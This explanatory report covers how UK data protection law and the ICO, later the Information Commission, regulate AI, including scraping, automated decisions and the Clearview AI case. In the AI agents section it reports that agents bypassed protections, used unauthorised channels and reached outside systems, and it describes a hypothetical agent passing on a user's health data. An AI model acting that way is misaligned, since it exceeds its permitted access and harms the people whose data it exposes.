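# The UK Information Commissioner's Office and the regulation of AI through data protection law

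## Why does a data protection regulator oversee AI in the UK?

The Information Commission, which replaced the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on 30 September 2026, is the UK's data protection regulator. It enforces the Data Protection Act 2018 and the UK GDPR, the general data protection law that the UK kept from EU law after Brexit. Neither law was written with today's AI in mind, but the UK has no general AI statute and most AI systems use information about people at some stage, so much of the law that binds AI developers and users in the UK is data protection law.

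### Where AI meets personal data

Personal data is information relating to a living person who is or can be identified. Developers train AI models on huge collections of text and images, much of it copied from the web and full of names, faces and opinions. Users type information about themselves and other people into their prompts. A model's output may describe a real person, sometimes falsely. Organisations also use AI to help decide who gets a loan, a benefit payment or a job interview.

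Data protection law covers all of this because it applies to "processing", a legal term for doing almost anything with personal data, including just storing it. William Malcolm, then the ICO's executive director for regulatory risk and innovation, told MPs and peers in February 2026 that the ICO's remit ran to "anywhere that personal data are processed in the AI supply chain", from the training of a model to a health app on someone's phone. (The hearing appears in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026).)

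Suppose a supermarket chain buys a tool that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. The CVs are personal data, and so are the scores, since each score relates to a particular applicant. The supermarket is the controller because it decides why and how to use the data, and it carries most of the legal duties. The software company that runs the ranking on the supermarket's behalf is a processor, which has fewer duties. If the company also keeps the CVs to improve its own product, it becomes a controller for that use, because it is using them for its own purpose.

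The supermarket needs a lawful basis, one of a short list of legal grounds for using personal data. Consent is on the list, but an applicant who thinks refusing will rule them out isn't consenting freely. Legitimate interests is a more likely ground. To rely on it, the supermarket must have a real purpose (filling vacancies), need the data for that purpose, and weigh the purpose against the applicants' interests.

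Some of the CVs will mention a disability, a trade union or a church. These details are special category data, which the supermarket can use only if it meets a further legal condition. Ranking job applicants by machine is likely to be high-risk, so the supermarket must write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it starts, setting out the risks to applicants and what it will do about them. If it cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator before going ahead.

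### The principles and the powers

Having a lawful basis is only the start. The UK GDPR also has seven principles that every controller must follow, and they bear on AI in different ways:

- **Lawfulness, fairness and transparency.** The supermarket has to tell applicants what it does with their CVs, and it must not treat them unfairly, for instance by using a tool that marks people down for a career break to have children.
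- **Purpose limitation.** An organisation that collects data for one purpose cannot freely reuse it for an incompatible one. This matters whenever a company wants to train a model on old customer records.
- **Data minimisation.** Controllers may use only the personal data that they need.
- **Accuracy.** Personal data should be correct and, where necessary, up to date, which is awkward for systems that produce plausible but false statements about people.
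- **Storage limitation.** Controllers should not keep personal data for longer than they need it.
- **Security.** They must protect it against loss, theft and misuse.
- **Accountability.** They must be able to show that they comply. The DPIA is a large part of how they do so.

Some of these principles fit AI badly. Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that reducing the data that goes into a model can sometimes make it more biased, so minimisation can conflict with fairness. People also have a right to have their data deleted, but Malcolm pointed out that developers cannot simply delete what a trained model has learned about someone and may have to block or filter its output instead. Overall, Malcolm thought that the principles had lasted well and that regulators and companies must work out how to apply them, but accepted that the government also had some new tensions to look at.

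The regulator can demand answers with an information notice and inspect how an organisation handles data under an assessment notice. With an enforcement notice, it can legally require an organisation to take or stop specified steps. It often issues a preliminary notice first, stating its provisional findings and inviting a reply. The regulator imposes fines through a monetary penalty notice. For the more serious breaches, including breaches of the principles, the maximum is £17.5 million or 4% of an organisation's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes £437.5 million, as it does for the largest technology companies. For lesser breaches, such as failing to carry out a DPIA, the maximum is £8.7 million or 2%.

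The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which amended UK data protection law, did not change those maximum fines but gave the regulator more powers to investigate. Most of its remaining data protection provisions came into force on 5 February 2026. According to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026), the new powers include compelling witnesses to attend interviews and requiring technical reports. Malcolm said that third parties would write these reports at the company's expense, and that the reports would let the regulator see how companies build and test their models. The Act also raised the maximum fine under separate rules on electronic marketing and cookies to the same £17.5 million or 4%.

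The regulator has no power to approve AI products before launch. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI to medicines, which need approval, and asked whether the regulators present could refuse a new AI product. Malcolm replied that organisations must consult the ICO about high-risk processing, "but we have no veto as such".

### Existing regulators instead of an AI law

The UK government deliberately left AI to existing regulators such as the Information Commissioner's Office. In March 2023 it published a white paper with five principles for them to interpret and apply within their own remits: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The principles had no statutory force, and the government did not plan to create a new AI regulator. According to *AI laws and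 regulation in the United Kingdom*, a guide by the law firm CMS, ministers believed that a cross-sector law with a single regulator would hold back innovation and make it harder to respond quickly as the technology changed.

This is usually called the sector-led approach, although the ICO covered the whole economy rather than a single sector. Labour kept the approach after winning the 2024 election. In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, gave the current version of the argument in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), saying that AI has so many applications that the "vast majority" of systems should be regulated at the point of use.

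In February 2024, ministers asked the main regulators to publish their approaches to AI by 30 April, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes strategic approach to AI*. The law firm Pinsent Masons counted thirteen that did so. The ICO published its response on the day of the deadline, according to *The UK ICO Publishes Its Strategy on AI Governance* (Simon, Levi and colleagues, 2024).

The ICO could answer largely by pointing to law it already enforced. Security, transparency, fairness and accountability are data protection principles. No data protection principle matches contestability and redress, but people have legal rights to see their data, correct it, object to its use and challenge certain automated decisions. The white paper's fairness principle is voluntary, but a company can be fined 4% of its turnover for breaching the fairness principle in the UK GDPR. The ICO's reply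 therefore gave the voluntary principles some legal force for any AI system that handles personal data.

Several regulators may have jurisdiction over the same AI product, and four of them coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the communications regulator, Ofcom, set it up in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined later.

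For example, *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models* (Almond and Hayter, 2025), an article that two officials published through the forum, sets out a shared ICO and CMA position on foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and others adapt to many uses. Some developers let anyone download and modify their models, while others keep control and sell access. The regulators said they favoured neither approach. A developer that releases a model openly loses control over what others do with it, so if it relies on licence terms to protect personal data, it has to show that the terms work in practice. The regulators also warned companies against reading data protection law too strictly as an excuse for keeping data from competitors. Without coordination, a company could use one regulator's rules to avoid the other's in this way.

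However, the forum has no powers of its own over AI, and its members' remits leave gaps. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that some new activities of AI chatbots and image generators did not fall clearly within online safety law. Breeze also knew of no UK body that regulated legal disinformation aimed at adults.

### Harms that involve no personal data

The biggest limit on the data protection regulator is that it can act only on harms that involve personal data. If an AI agent breaks into a water company's control system, or a chatbot helps someone make a weapon, the damage could be enormous without any misuse of personal data. The regulator would then have no breach of data protection law to enforce against. At the hearing, Malcolm said the ICO had the powers it needed "to the extent that those harms relate to the processing of personal data". When the Labour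 MP Alex Sobel asked whether that focus was too narrow for AI, Malcolm accepted that there were open questions about foundation models, which the government was considering.

*Guardrails for growth*, a report of 18 November 2026 by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists what UK regulation of the most advanced AI lacks, including statutory powers to access models, safety evidence before release, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop. The regulator can order a company to stop misusing personal data, which might amount to a shutdown for some AI products, but it cannot issue such an order just because a model is dangerous.

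### Is there an AI bill?

No government AI bill exists as of early December 2026. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that year signalled legislation. Stephenson Harwood's *AI regulation in the UK* notes that no bill followed. In January, Hersey (2026) wrote for the legal news service MLex that it was no longer clear whether one would ever appear. The House of Lords had two AI bills at that point, both introduced by individual members.

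Pressure to legislate has grown since then. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the legal landscape as "patchy and confused" and called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. Around the same time, Narayan was saying that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026). By 12 October, the minister was saying that the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

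In its reply to the committee on 20 November, the government stressed the role of existing regulators. Ten days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told another parliamentary committee that agreement on common international principles should come before national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham hopes to get that agreement at a G20 summit in November 2027, and there is no timetable for a bill.

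The closest the government has come to AI legislation is an amendment to a cyber security bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece critical of the plan, says the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies and require them to test their models if their products supply critical services such as energy. It would fill a different gap from the one data protection law fills.

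### Growth and the watchdog

Ministers also want regulators to help AI spread. In January 2026 the technology and business secretaries wrote to 19 regulators, including the ICO, asking each to publish a plan for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on its progress every year (DSIT and DBT, *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, 2026).

The ICO (2026) published its plan on 29 May. For the following year it promised work on a code of practice for AI, guidance on AI agents, and help for consumers as AI services become more personalised. Ward's *Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's summary, also lists a resource to help small firms and public bodies check off-the-shelf AI tools before buying them, and a streamlined version of the ICO's "sandbox", where companies develop products with the regulator's advice.

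One objection is that a regulator that must report each year on how it has helped companies adopt AI may hesitate to fine one of them. The 2025 Act adds to this pressure by requiring the regulator to consider the desirability of promoting innovation and competition, although its principal objective still includes securing an appropriate level of protection for personal data. Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights* reported that expert witnesses told the human rights committee the UK's approach was "deregulatory" and would fail to protect people's rights. They were criticising the government more than the ICO. But the ICO had also been criticised for cutting fines for public bodies and relying more on reprimands, a policy that some experts called unfair and misguided, according to Muncaster (2026) in *Information Commissioner Resigns After Workplace Investigation*.

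The ICO argues that trust helps adoption. John Edwards, then the Information Commissioner, made this case to the prime minister in January 2025. BCLP's *Information Commissioner's open letter to the UK Prime Minister* (2025) summarises his argument that data protection secures public trust and consumer confidence and gives businesses certainty to build on. Malcolm likewise told the committee that growth and protection "do not need to be in tension", because the ICO tries to get privacy built into products early and still uses its powers where it sees harm.

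The argument from trust is plausible up to a point. People who expect a chatbot to leak their medical worries will probably use it less, and companies like to know the rules. But if a company profits from a use of data that its customers never notice, trust won't suffer, at least for a while, and enforcement has a cost with no visible benefit for growth. The argument also leaves open how much regulation is needed. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues for stronger safeguards from the same premise, that AI will not spread through the economy if people do not trust it. The regulator's use of its powers is better evidence of its approach than its letters to ministers.

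### From one commissioner to a board

Until 30 September 2026, the ICO was a "corporation sole", meaning that all its legal powers belonged to one person, the Information Commissioner. The 2025 Act then transferred those powers to the Information Commission, whose executive and non-executive members take decisions collectively. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) says that the regulator's role, responsibilities and powers stay the same. A fine or an order against an AI company therefore rests on the same law as before.

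Nandy (2026) told Parliament in *Launch of the Independent Review of Culture, Accountability and Governance* that Edwards resigned in June 2026 after an independent investigation upheld multiple allegations about his conduct. On 26 November the government launched a review of the organisation's culture, accountability and governance. The barrister Karon Monaghan is leading the review, which should report in early 2027.

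The new body started work without a permanent head. Paul Arnold is its interim chief executive, and the government was still recruiting a chair on 30 September. Eight weeks later, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026) described a board of seven non-executive members and an interim chief executive, but did not name a chair.

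## What does the regulator require of people who build and use AI?

Parliament wrote most of UK data protection law in general terms, so developers and users of AI depend on the regulator to explain how it applies to web scraping, chatbots or automated hiring. Those explanations provide much of the detail but carry less legal weight than the law itself.

### Law, codes and guidance

Acts of Parliament bind everyone, as do the regulations that ministers make under them.

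Guidance is the regulator's view of what the law requires. To fine a company, the regulator must show that the company broke the law, not merely that it ignored guidance, and a tribunal may interpret the law differently. Ignoring guidance is still risky, because the regulator also decides whom to investigate.

A statutory code of practice has more force than guidance. Legislation requires the regulator to write it, and either House of Parliament can reject it. The courts and the regulator must take a code into account where it is relevant, although breaking it is not unlawful in itself.

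Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the regulator to write a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) notes that this matters to any organisation that uses AI to make or support decisions about people, even if it bought the tool from someone else. The ICO wanted a statutory code so that there would be a single set of rules for developing and using AI, according to WiredGov's *ICO publishes update to government on economic growth commitments*. Poireault (2026) reported in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* that the code was still forthcoming in October 2026.

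For now, the main text is the ICO's 2020 guidance on AI and data protection. The ICO revised it in March 2023 after businesses asked what fairness means for AI. The revision distinguished fairness in law from "algorithmic fairness", which refers to statistical tests that compare how a system treats different groups. A hiring tool that selects men and women at the same rate might pass such a test and still be unfair in law if it secretly read applicants' social media. The revision also covered how unfairness can enter at each stage of an AI system's life, starting with how the problem is defined.

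In December 2024 the ICO promised to update this guidance to cover generative AI and reflect what became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The update had not appeared by mid-November 2026. The Information Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a 13 November report on AI in online advertising, lists the new guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

### The 2024 consultation on generative AI

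The March 2023 revision came a few months after the launch of ChatGPT and left many questions about generative AI open. The ICO took up five of them in a consultation that began in January 2024 and received 214 responses, 192 of them from organisations. In its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024), published on 12 December, the ICO kept its positions on purpose limitation, accuracy and who the controller is, and updated those on individual rights and web scraping.

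On purpose limitation, the ICO considered how a developer can state a specific purpose for a model that people may use for almost anything. It concluded that collecting the data, training a model and building an application on that model are separate purposes, and that the developer must define each one. The developer must also check that any reuse of older data is compatible with the original purpose. Technology trade bodies objected that development and deployment run in a cycle, since some models keep learning from use. The ICO kept its position but said it would consider giving examples of a sufficiently specific purpose.

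In its consultation on accuracy, the ICO asked how correct training data and outputs need to be. It said that this depends on the use. A tool that suggests plots for novels can make things up, while one that people rely on for facts needs to be much more accurate. One large developer replied that nobody could check every fact about every person in a training set. The ICO accepted that there are limits, but still expects developers to understand how accurate their data is and to be open about it. It also suggested labelling outputs and showing how reliable they are. A law firm made the good objection that developers have less reason to make their models accurate if a disclaimer is enough to comply. The ICO received little evidence on whether such measures work, and its position stayed largely the same.

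It is also hard to tell who is responsible for personal data when one company trains a model, another builds a product on it and a third supplies information to the product. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* gives the example of a plug-in that exchanges personal data with a travel booking website. The ICO looks at who is actually in control, regardless of the contract. A company that sells access to a closed model has already chosen the training data, the design and the safety measures, so it will often be a joint controller with its customer. Developers mostly preferred to be processors, but the ICO kept its position, adding that joint controllers can divide their duties and need not share each one equally.

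The question on individual rights was how people can see, correct or delete their data once a developer has trained a model on it. Developers said retraining a model to remove one person's data would be impractical, and proposed filtering the model's outputs instead. Civil society groups answered that users can get round filters with carefully written prompts, and that a developer that cannot respect people's rights should not deploy the model.

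The ICO took a position between the two. It said that filters may not be enough, because they leave the data in the model, but it did not demand retraining in every case. Its update said that developers must build in safeguards from the start and must not use Article 11 of the UK GDPR to avoid their duties. That article relieves a controller of some duties when it cannot identify the person concerned. A developer that relies on it has to show that it cannot identify the person, and give them a chance to supply more information.

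This position is weak in practice. Developers gave the ICO no clear, verifiable evidence of measures that would let people exercise their rights, and the ICO noted that "machine unlearning", which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, does not yet work at the scale of large models. In 2026 William Malcolm told MPs and peers that developers may have to block or filter outputs, which suggests that the regulator had not found a better method either.

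The ICO concluded that legitimate interests is the only lawful basis that could allow a developer to train a model on personal data scraped from the web. Consent does not work because the developer has no relationship with the people concerned, who could not have foreseen this use and could not easily withdraw their consent after training. The ICO at first thought that most generative AI training would need scraped data. After publishers and others described alternatives, such as licensing data that a publisher collects openly, it told developers to prove that they need to scrape.

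### Training a chatbot on scraped pages

Many developers told the ICO that they processed personal data only incidentally, and it replied that data protection law still applies. For example, a developer might scrape 50 million public web pages to train a chatbot, including a 2014 local newspaper story in which a woman talks about losing her job and falling into debt. Her name, town and debts are all personal data, even though the developer has no interest in her.

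To rely on legitimate interests, the developer first needs a purpose, which can be commercial. A specific purpose, such as "building a chatbot that helps small businesses write letters and answer customers", makes the rest of the test easier to apply. "Innovation" or "benefits to society" would be a poor choice, because the ICO expects evidence of benefits and does not assume that something new is good for people.

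The developer must then show necessity. It has to explain why it could not use a source that involves less risk to people, such as licensed articles. It might argue that licensed data is too narrow and would make the chatbot worse at everyday English, but it needs evidence for this. It also has to justify each type of data it collects. A chatbot that writes business letters may need millions of examples of ordinary prose, but not pages of home addresses.

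Finally, the developer must balance its interests against those of the people in the data. The woman who spoke to a local reporter is unlikely to have expected a company to train a chatbot on her story a decade later. The ICO warns that even if a practice is common in the industry, people may not reasonably expect it. The developer can improve its case by removing names before training, leaving out sensitive sites and testing whether the chatbot reveals personal details.

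The developer can still fail at this point if it is not transparent enough. If the woman does not know that the developer has her data, she cannot object or ask for its deletion. The developer may be exempt from contacting everyone if that would take disproportionate effort, but a notice saying that it trains on "publicly accessible information" would not help her find out whether it used her story. The ICO wants specific, accessible information that lets people and publishers understand what a developer has collected. A searchable list of scraped sites would be one way to provide it. Without something like this, her rights are of little use, and the developer will struggle to show that its interests outweigh hers.

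If a problem with its privacy notice causes the developer to fail the balancing test, the whole training run is unlawful, because the developer has no other lawful basis to rely on.

Strictly applied, this reasoning would threaten many existing models, since the ICO said in 2024 that many developers were not meeting even their basic transparency duties. It asked developers to improve transparency significantly "as a first step", but did not declare their models unlawful. Stephen Almond, then a senior ICO official, also warned that the ICO would focus on "organisations that are not doing enough", according to Slaughter and May's *ICO Gen AI consultation response*.

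### The October 2026 expectations

On 8 October 2026 the Information Commission published new expectations for developers of generative AI, alongside commitments from ten large companies. Jameson, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, explains in *Mind the gap* that the expectations cover five topics: transparency, lawful basis, individual rights, whether models contain personal data, and special category data.

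Much of this continues the 2024 positions. Developers must identify a lawful basis for using personal data, give people meaningful information about how their data is used, and let them exercise their rights. Developers must also show that their safeguards "materially reduce risk", as Poireault reported. The last requirement addresses a gap from 2024, when companies suggested many technical safeguards to the ICO but offered little proof that they worked.

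The duties of people who build and use AI depend partly on whether a trained model can itself contain personal data. Some developers argue that a model stores no one's data because it consists of billions of numbers. If they are right, their duties cover the training data and the outputs but not the model. Otherwise, anyone who holds a copy of a model containing personal data is storing that data, including a company that downloaded the model for free, and a person's right to deletion may extend to the model.

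The ICO has advised since 2020 that AI models can contain personal data, citing attacks that reconstruct training data from a model or reveal whether a particular person's data was in the training set. In 2024 it added that generative models may hold training data in a retrievable form, though it wanted more research on when this happens. It required developers to handle people's requests about the model itself "if a model contains personal data", so the requirement may apply to some models and not others.

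According to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026), the Information Commission again took a position in the October report on whether models contain personal data. It also pointed to growing evidence that people can extract training data from models, including email signatures and passwords. If someone can extract a real person's email signature from a model, it is hard to maintain that the model contains no personal data.

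### Special category data without a legal condition

The hardest legal problem for developers is special category data. To process it, they must meet one of the extra conditions in Article 9 of the UK GDPR, and none of these fits scraped training data well.

Explicit consent is impossible in practice because the developer does not know whom to ask. Another condition covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", such as a politician's public statement about their own cancer. But people also write online about a friend's depression or a colleague's religion, and a scraper cannot reliably tell these cases apart. The research condition requires a public interest and special safeguards, which a company building a commercial chatbot may be unable to show. The conditions for substantial public interest cover listed purposes such as preventing fraud, but not training a general-purpose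 model.

Filtering helps only partly. A developer can remove obvious medical records but may miss a sentence like "she missed church again because of the chemo", which reveals both religion and health without looking like a record. In 2024 the ICO allowed one narrow exception, saying that Article 9 does not apply where someone could infer a sensitive fact from the data but the controller does not intend to. That might cover a photograph of someone outside a mosque, but it would not cover the sentence about chemotherapy, which states the illness outright.

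The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, has proposed a way round the problem in draft guidelines on web scraping. It relies on *GC and Others*, a 2019 ruling in which the EU's highest court considered how the Article 9 ban applies to search engines. Under the draft, as Jameson describes it, a small amount of special category data that a developer collects by accident may fall outside the ban if four conditions hold:

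- the processing resembles what a search engine does
- the developer did not mean to collect the data
- it was genuinely difficult to know beforehand whether scraping would capture it
- the developer takes measures to prevent its dissemination.

The EDPB's draft does not bind the UK, and it conflicts with what the ICO said in 2024. The ICO held that a controller's intention is irrelevant where data directly states something sensitive. It also warned developers not to assume that rulings about search engines apply to them. A search engine points people to existing pages and can remove a link when someone complains, while a generative model creates new text and makes removal much harder. This difference is also a problem for the draft, because a developer would have to argue that training a model resembles running a search engine.

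The UK position is therefore formally stricter, but it leaves developers without a clear way to comply. Mondaq's *UK Information Commissioner's Office launches AI and biometrics strategy* listed special category data among the issues that were still unclear after the 2024 consultation. Stan reported that in October 2026 the Information Commission still said that current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with data protection law, and that it was raising the problems with the government. Ministers could add a condition through regulations, without a new Act, but they would have to decide what safeguards to require.

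### Automated decisions about people

Companies that only use AI face different questions, especially when it makes decisions for them. Until 5 February 2026, Article 22 of the UK GDPR banned organisations from making significant decisions about people by automated means alone, unless the decision was necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorised it, or the person had explicitly consented. A decision is significant if it affects someone's legal position or has a similarly serious effect, as rejecting a job application normally does.

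Section 80 of the 2025 Act replaced that article, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. The general ban now applies only to decisions based entirely or partly on special category data, as Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters April 2026* (2026) explains. For other significant decisions, an organisation can use automation on most of the ordinary lawful bases, including legitimate interests, if it provides four safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them put their side, contest the outcome and get a human to intervene.

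The supermarket that ranks job applicants by machine, for example, receives 4,000 applications for 50 jobs, and its software rejects 3,500 of them before any human looks. Under the old rules, the supermarket needed one of the three exceptions. It might have argued that it needed automated sorting to reach the stage of offering contracts, but that argument was open to challenge. It can now rely on legitimate interests, as long as it tells the 3,500 applicants that software rejected them and has staff who can reconsider a case and reverse the result.

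The supermarket also has to keep special category data out of the decision. If the software scores applicants on a disability or trade union work mentioned in a CV, the decision is partly based on such data and the stricter rules apply. The supermarket would then need explicit consent, or else a contract or legal authority combined with a substantial public interest, which few employers could show. Deleting the details before scoring is safer than relying on the software not to use them.

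These rules apply whenever a decision has no "meaningful human involvement", so they still cover the supermarket if a manager approves 3,500 rejections with one click. A less obvious case is a recruiter who carefully reads the 200 top-ranked CVs and never opens the rest. The recruiter is meaningfully involved in the decisions about those 200 applicants, but probably not in the decisions about everyone else.

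The new rules shift work from employers to applicants. Employers once needed a justification before they automated a significant decision, but now the main protections apply after the decision is made. These protections rely on applicants to suspect a mistake and complain, and many won't. Employers that automate these decisions must still write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and treat applicants fairly, whether or not anyone complains.

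How well the safeguards work will depend partly on what the regulator accepts as meaningful involvement. In *Next steps*, the ICO promised public consultations in 2026 on updated guidance about automated decisions, but it had not published the final guidance by mid-November. Organisations have therefore been applying new rules for most of the year without final guidance.

### AI agents

AI agents add to these problems because they take actions as well as answer questions. Lewis Silkin's *ICO Tech Futures report* (2026) describes agentic AI as systems that combine language abilities with tools, memory and adaptive decision-making, so they can plan and carry out open-ended tasks with little human direction. The ICO published its first detailed analysis of agentic AI on 8 January 2026. Skadden's *UK Regulator to Agentic AI Developers and Deployers* (2026) stresses that existing data protection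 law applies to agents in full.

A woman might ask an agent to book a holiday and give it access to her email. The agent might then find messages about her dialysis, work out that she needs a hotel near a clinic, and pass this on to a booking site. Even if she likes the hotel, the agent has used health data that she never thought to mention, and it may have read hundreds of irrelevant messages to find it. If its provider defines the purpose as "helping with whatever the user asks", that places almost no limit on how the agent uses her data. It is also unclear whether the agent's provider, the developer of the underlying model or the booking site is the controller at each step. SCL's *ICO issues report on agentic AI* lists these among the risks that the ICO identified, along with new security threats and a growing number of automated decisions.

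The January report also explored scenarios for how agents might develop. In one, agents are highly capable but few people use them, and agents that work as intended can still cause harm by gathering personal data from many places and combining it. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) called the analysis perhaps the most comprehensive by any regulator so far, but noted that it did not include detailed guidance for companies.

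In January the ICO considered AI agents to be at an early stage, with many uses unproven. By October the Information Commission was citing reports that agents had bypassed protections, used unauthorised channels and reached outside systems such as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Richard Nevinson, the Commission's director of technology regulation, said that agents' autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance".

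On 8 October the ICO opened a six-week call for evidence. Its six themes include security, logging and who counts as the controller (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). Its 30 detailed technical questions cover identifiers for individual agents, logs that reveal tampering, and the isolation of sessions, which would stop an agent from carrying one customer's data into another customer's task (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*).

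Logs and identifiers matter for accountability because, if an agent sends someone's medical details to the wrong company, the controller needs to find out which agent did it, on whose instructions and with what data. The call for evidence closed on 20 November, and the regulator will use the responses in its guidance on agents and in the statutory code.

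## Can UK law reach a foreign company that collects faces from the web?

The regulator's rules on web scraping have little effect on a company outside its jurisdiction. Clearview AI, an American company that sells a facial recognition search engine, has argued since 2022 that the regulator has no jurisdiction over it. A UK tribunal accepted this argument in 2023, a higher tribunal rejected it in 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2026.

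### How the search engine works

Clearview uses automated programs to copy photographs from public web pages. With each photograph it saves the address of the page and, where it can, the caption, along with the name and description on any social media profile. It discards pictures that contain no face. In the rest, a machine learning algorithm turns each face into a vector, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Photographs of the same person produce similar numbers, so the system stores them close together, which makes searching quicker.

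A client, such as a police officer in Panama, uploads a photograph of an unknown suspect. The system turns that face into a vector too, compares it with the stored ones and returns up to 120 similar images, closest first. The officer can click through to the web page each image came from. The officer, not the software, decides whether two photographs show the same person.

According to evidence from Clearview's general counsel, set out in the Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the company's database held more than 20 billion images in October 2022 and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day. Clearview's scrapers do not get past passwords. Its own general crawler obeys the files that websites use to exclude search engines, but some outside scrapers it relies on ignore them.

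Suppose a running club in Leeds posts a picture of a member finishing a race, with her name in the caption. If Clearview copies the picture, it adds her face to the database that foreign police search, although she has never dealt with the company and probably hasn't heard of it.

When the ICO acted, Clearview's clients were law enforcement and national security bodies, and their contractors, in the US and other countries, including Brazil, Mexico, Panama and the Dominican Republic. None was in the UK, though a small number of UK organisations had tried the service between June 2019 and March 2020, running 721 searches.

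### The fine and the order

The ICO investigated Clearview jointly with its Australian counterpart. It first proposed a penalty of £17 million, close to the legal maximum, but six months later, in May 2022, it reduced the fine to £7,552,800, according to Decision Marketing's *Red faces at ICO as Clearview AI overturns £7.5m fine*. The ICO also issued an enforcement notice ordering Clearview to stop collecting UK residents' data from the public internet and to delete what it already had, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO seeks to appeal data privacy decision on Clearview AI*.

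The alleged breaches covered most of a controller's main duties. The ICO said Clearview had no lawful basis for using the images and met none of the extra conditions for biometric data, which is special category data. It also said Clearview had not told people it held their data, had not respected their rights to see it, have it deleted or object to its use, and had not written a data protection impact assessment. Anyone who asked whether they were in the database had to supply more information, including a photograph. According to SCL's *First-Tier Tribunal overturns fine of £7.5 million by ICO on Clearview AI*, this may have put people off objecting.

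### Why the First-tier Tribunal ruled for Clearview

Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to the ICO's decisions. Before looking at the alleged breaches, the tribunal considered whether the ICO had any power over Clearview. That depended on the law's territorial scope (which places and persons it reaches) and its material scope (which kinds of activity it covers).

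The UK GDPR can apply to a company with no base in the UK if its processing is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK, as far as that behaviour takes place there. The tribunal said that behaviour is more than identity. A description of behaviour would include a verb, so where a person is, what they are doing and who they are with would count, but their height or date of birth would not. Clearview's clients wanted this sort of information to find suspects and gather evidence, and the tribunal held that even a single search could be monitoring.

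The tribunal did not think that Clearview itself monitored anyone, because sorting faces into vectors was "an automated, mathematical exercise" that revealed nothing about behaviour. But the clients could not have done their monitoring without the database, and Clearview had no other reason to build it, so its processing was related to their monitoring. The tribunal also found it more likely than not that some of the monitoring concerned people's behaviour in the UK, although foreign police would be less likely to get a match for someone there. Clearview was therefore within the law's territorial scope.

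However, the tribunal held that Clearview's processing was outside the law's material scope. The EU GDPR does not cover activities "outside the scope of Union law", and the UK kept this exclusion for companies based abroad. Both sides agreed that the UK could not regulate how a foreign government polices its own country. The tribunal accepted Clearview's evidence that all its clients used its service for law enforcement or national security. It concluded that Clearview's own processing took place in the course of those excluded activities, and therefore that the ICO had no power to issue the fine or the order.

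This makes some sense. If the UK cannot tell Panama's police how to investigate a crime, it seems odd that the UK could take away the tool they use. But the tribunal barely explained why an exemption for a government should also cover a company that sells to that government.

### Does serving foreign states exempt a private company?

The ICO appealed to the Upper Tribunal on four grounds. Three judges heard the case in June 2025 and upheld three of the grounds on 6 October.

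The first two grounds concerned material scope. The ICO argued that the First-tier Tribunal was wrong to exempt all of Clearview's clients, some of which were private contractors, and that Clearview would not be exempt even if its clients were. Both arguments depended on the meaning of "outside the scope of Union law".

Privacy International, a charity that the tribunal allowed to intervene, offered the narrowest reading. It argued that the phrase refers only to powers, such as national security, that member states kept rather than gave to the EU. On this reading the exclusion does not concern foreign governments, which international law already protects. The ICO thought the phrase did cover foreign governments, but agreed that a private company could escape only if international law protected it too.

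Clearview replied that Privacy International's reading made the exclusion pointless, because the EU treaties already define which powers the member states kept. Its barrister, Anya Proops KC, argued that the exclusion must exist to prevent "back door" regulation of foreign states through the companies that serve them. She said that when a police officer uploads a photograph, Clearview's processing and the officer's effectively merge, so regulating one means regulating the other.

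The judges preferred Privacy International's reading. They said a law may simply confirm a division of powers to reassure the member states. Proops had compared EU law to the rules of a members' club, and the judges thought it would be strange for such rules to deal with non-members. They also rejected the idea that Clearview's processing merged with its clients'. The client uploads a picture, Clearview searches its database and sends a report, and the client decides what to do with it. These are separate tasks, and Clearview has collected and sorted the images before the first begins.

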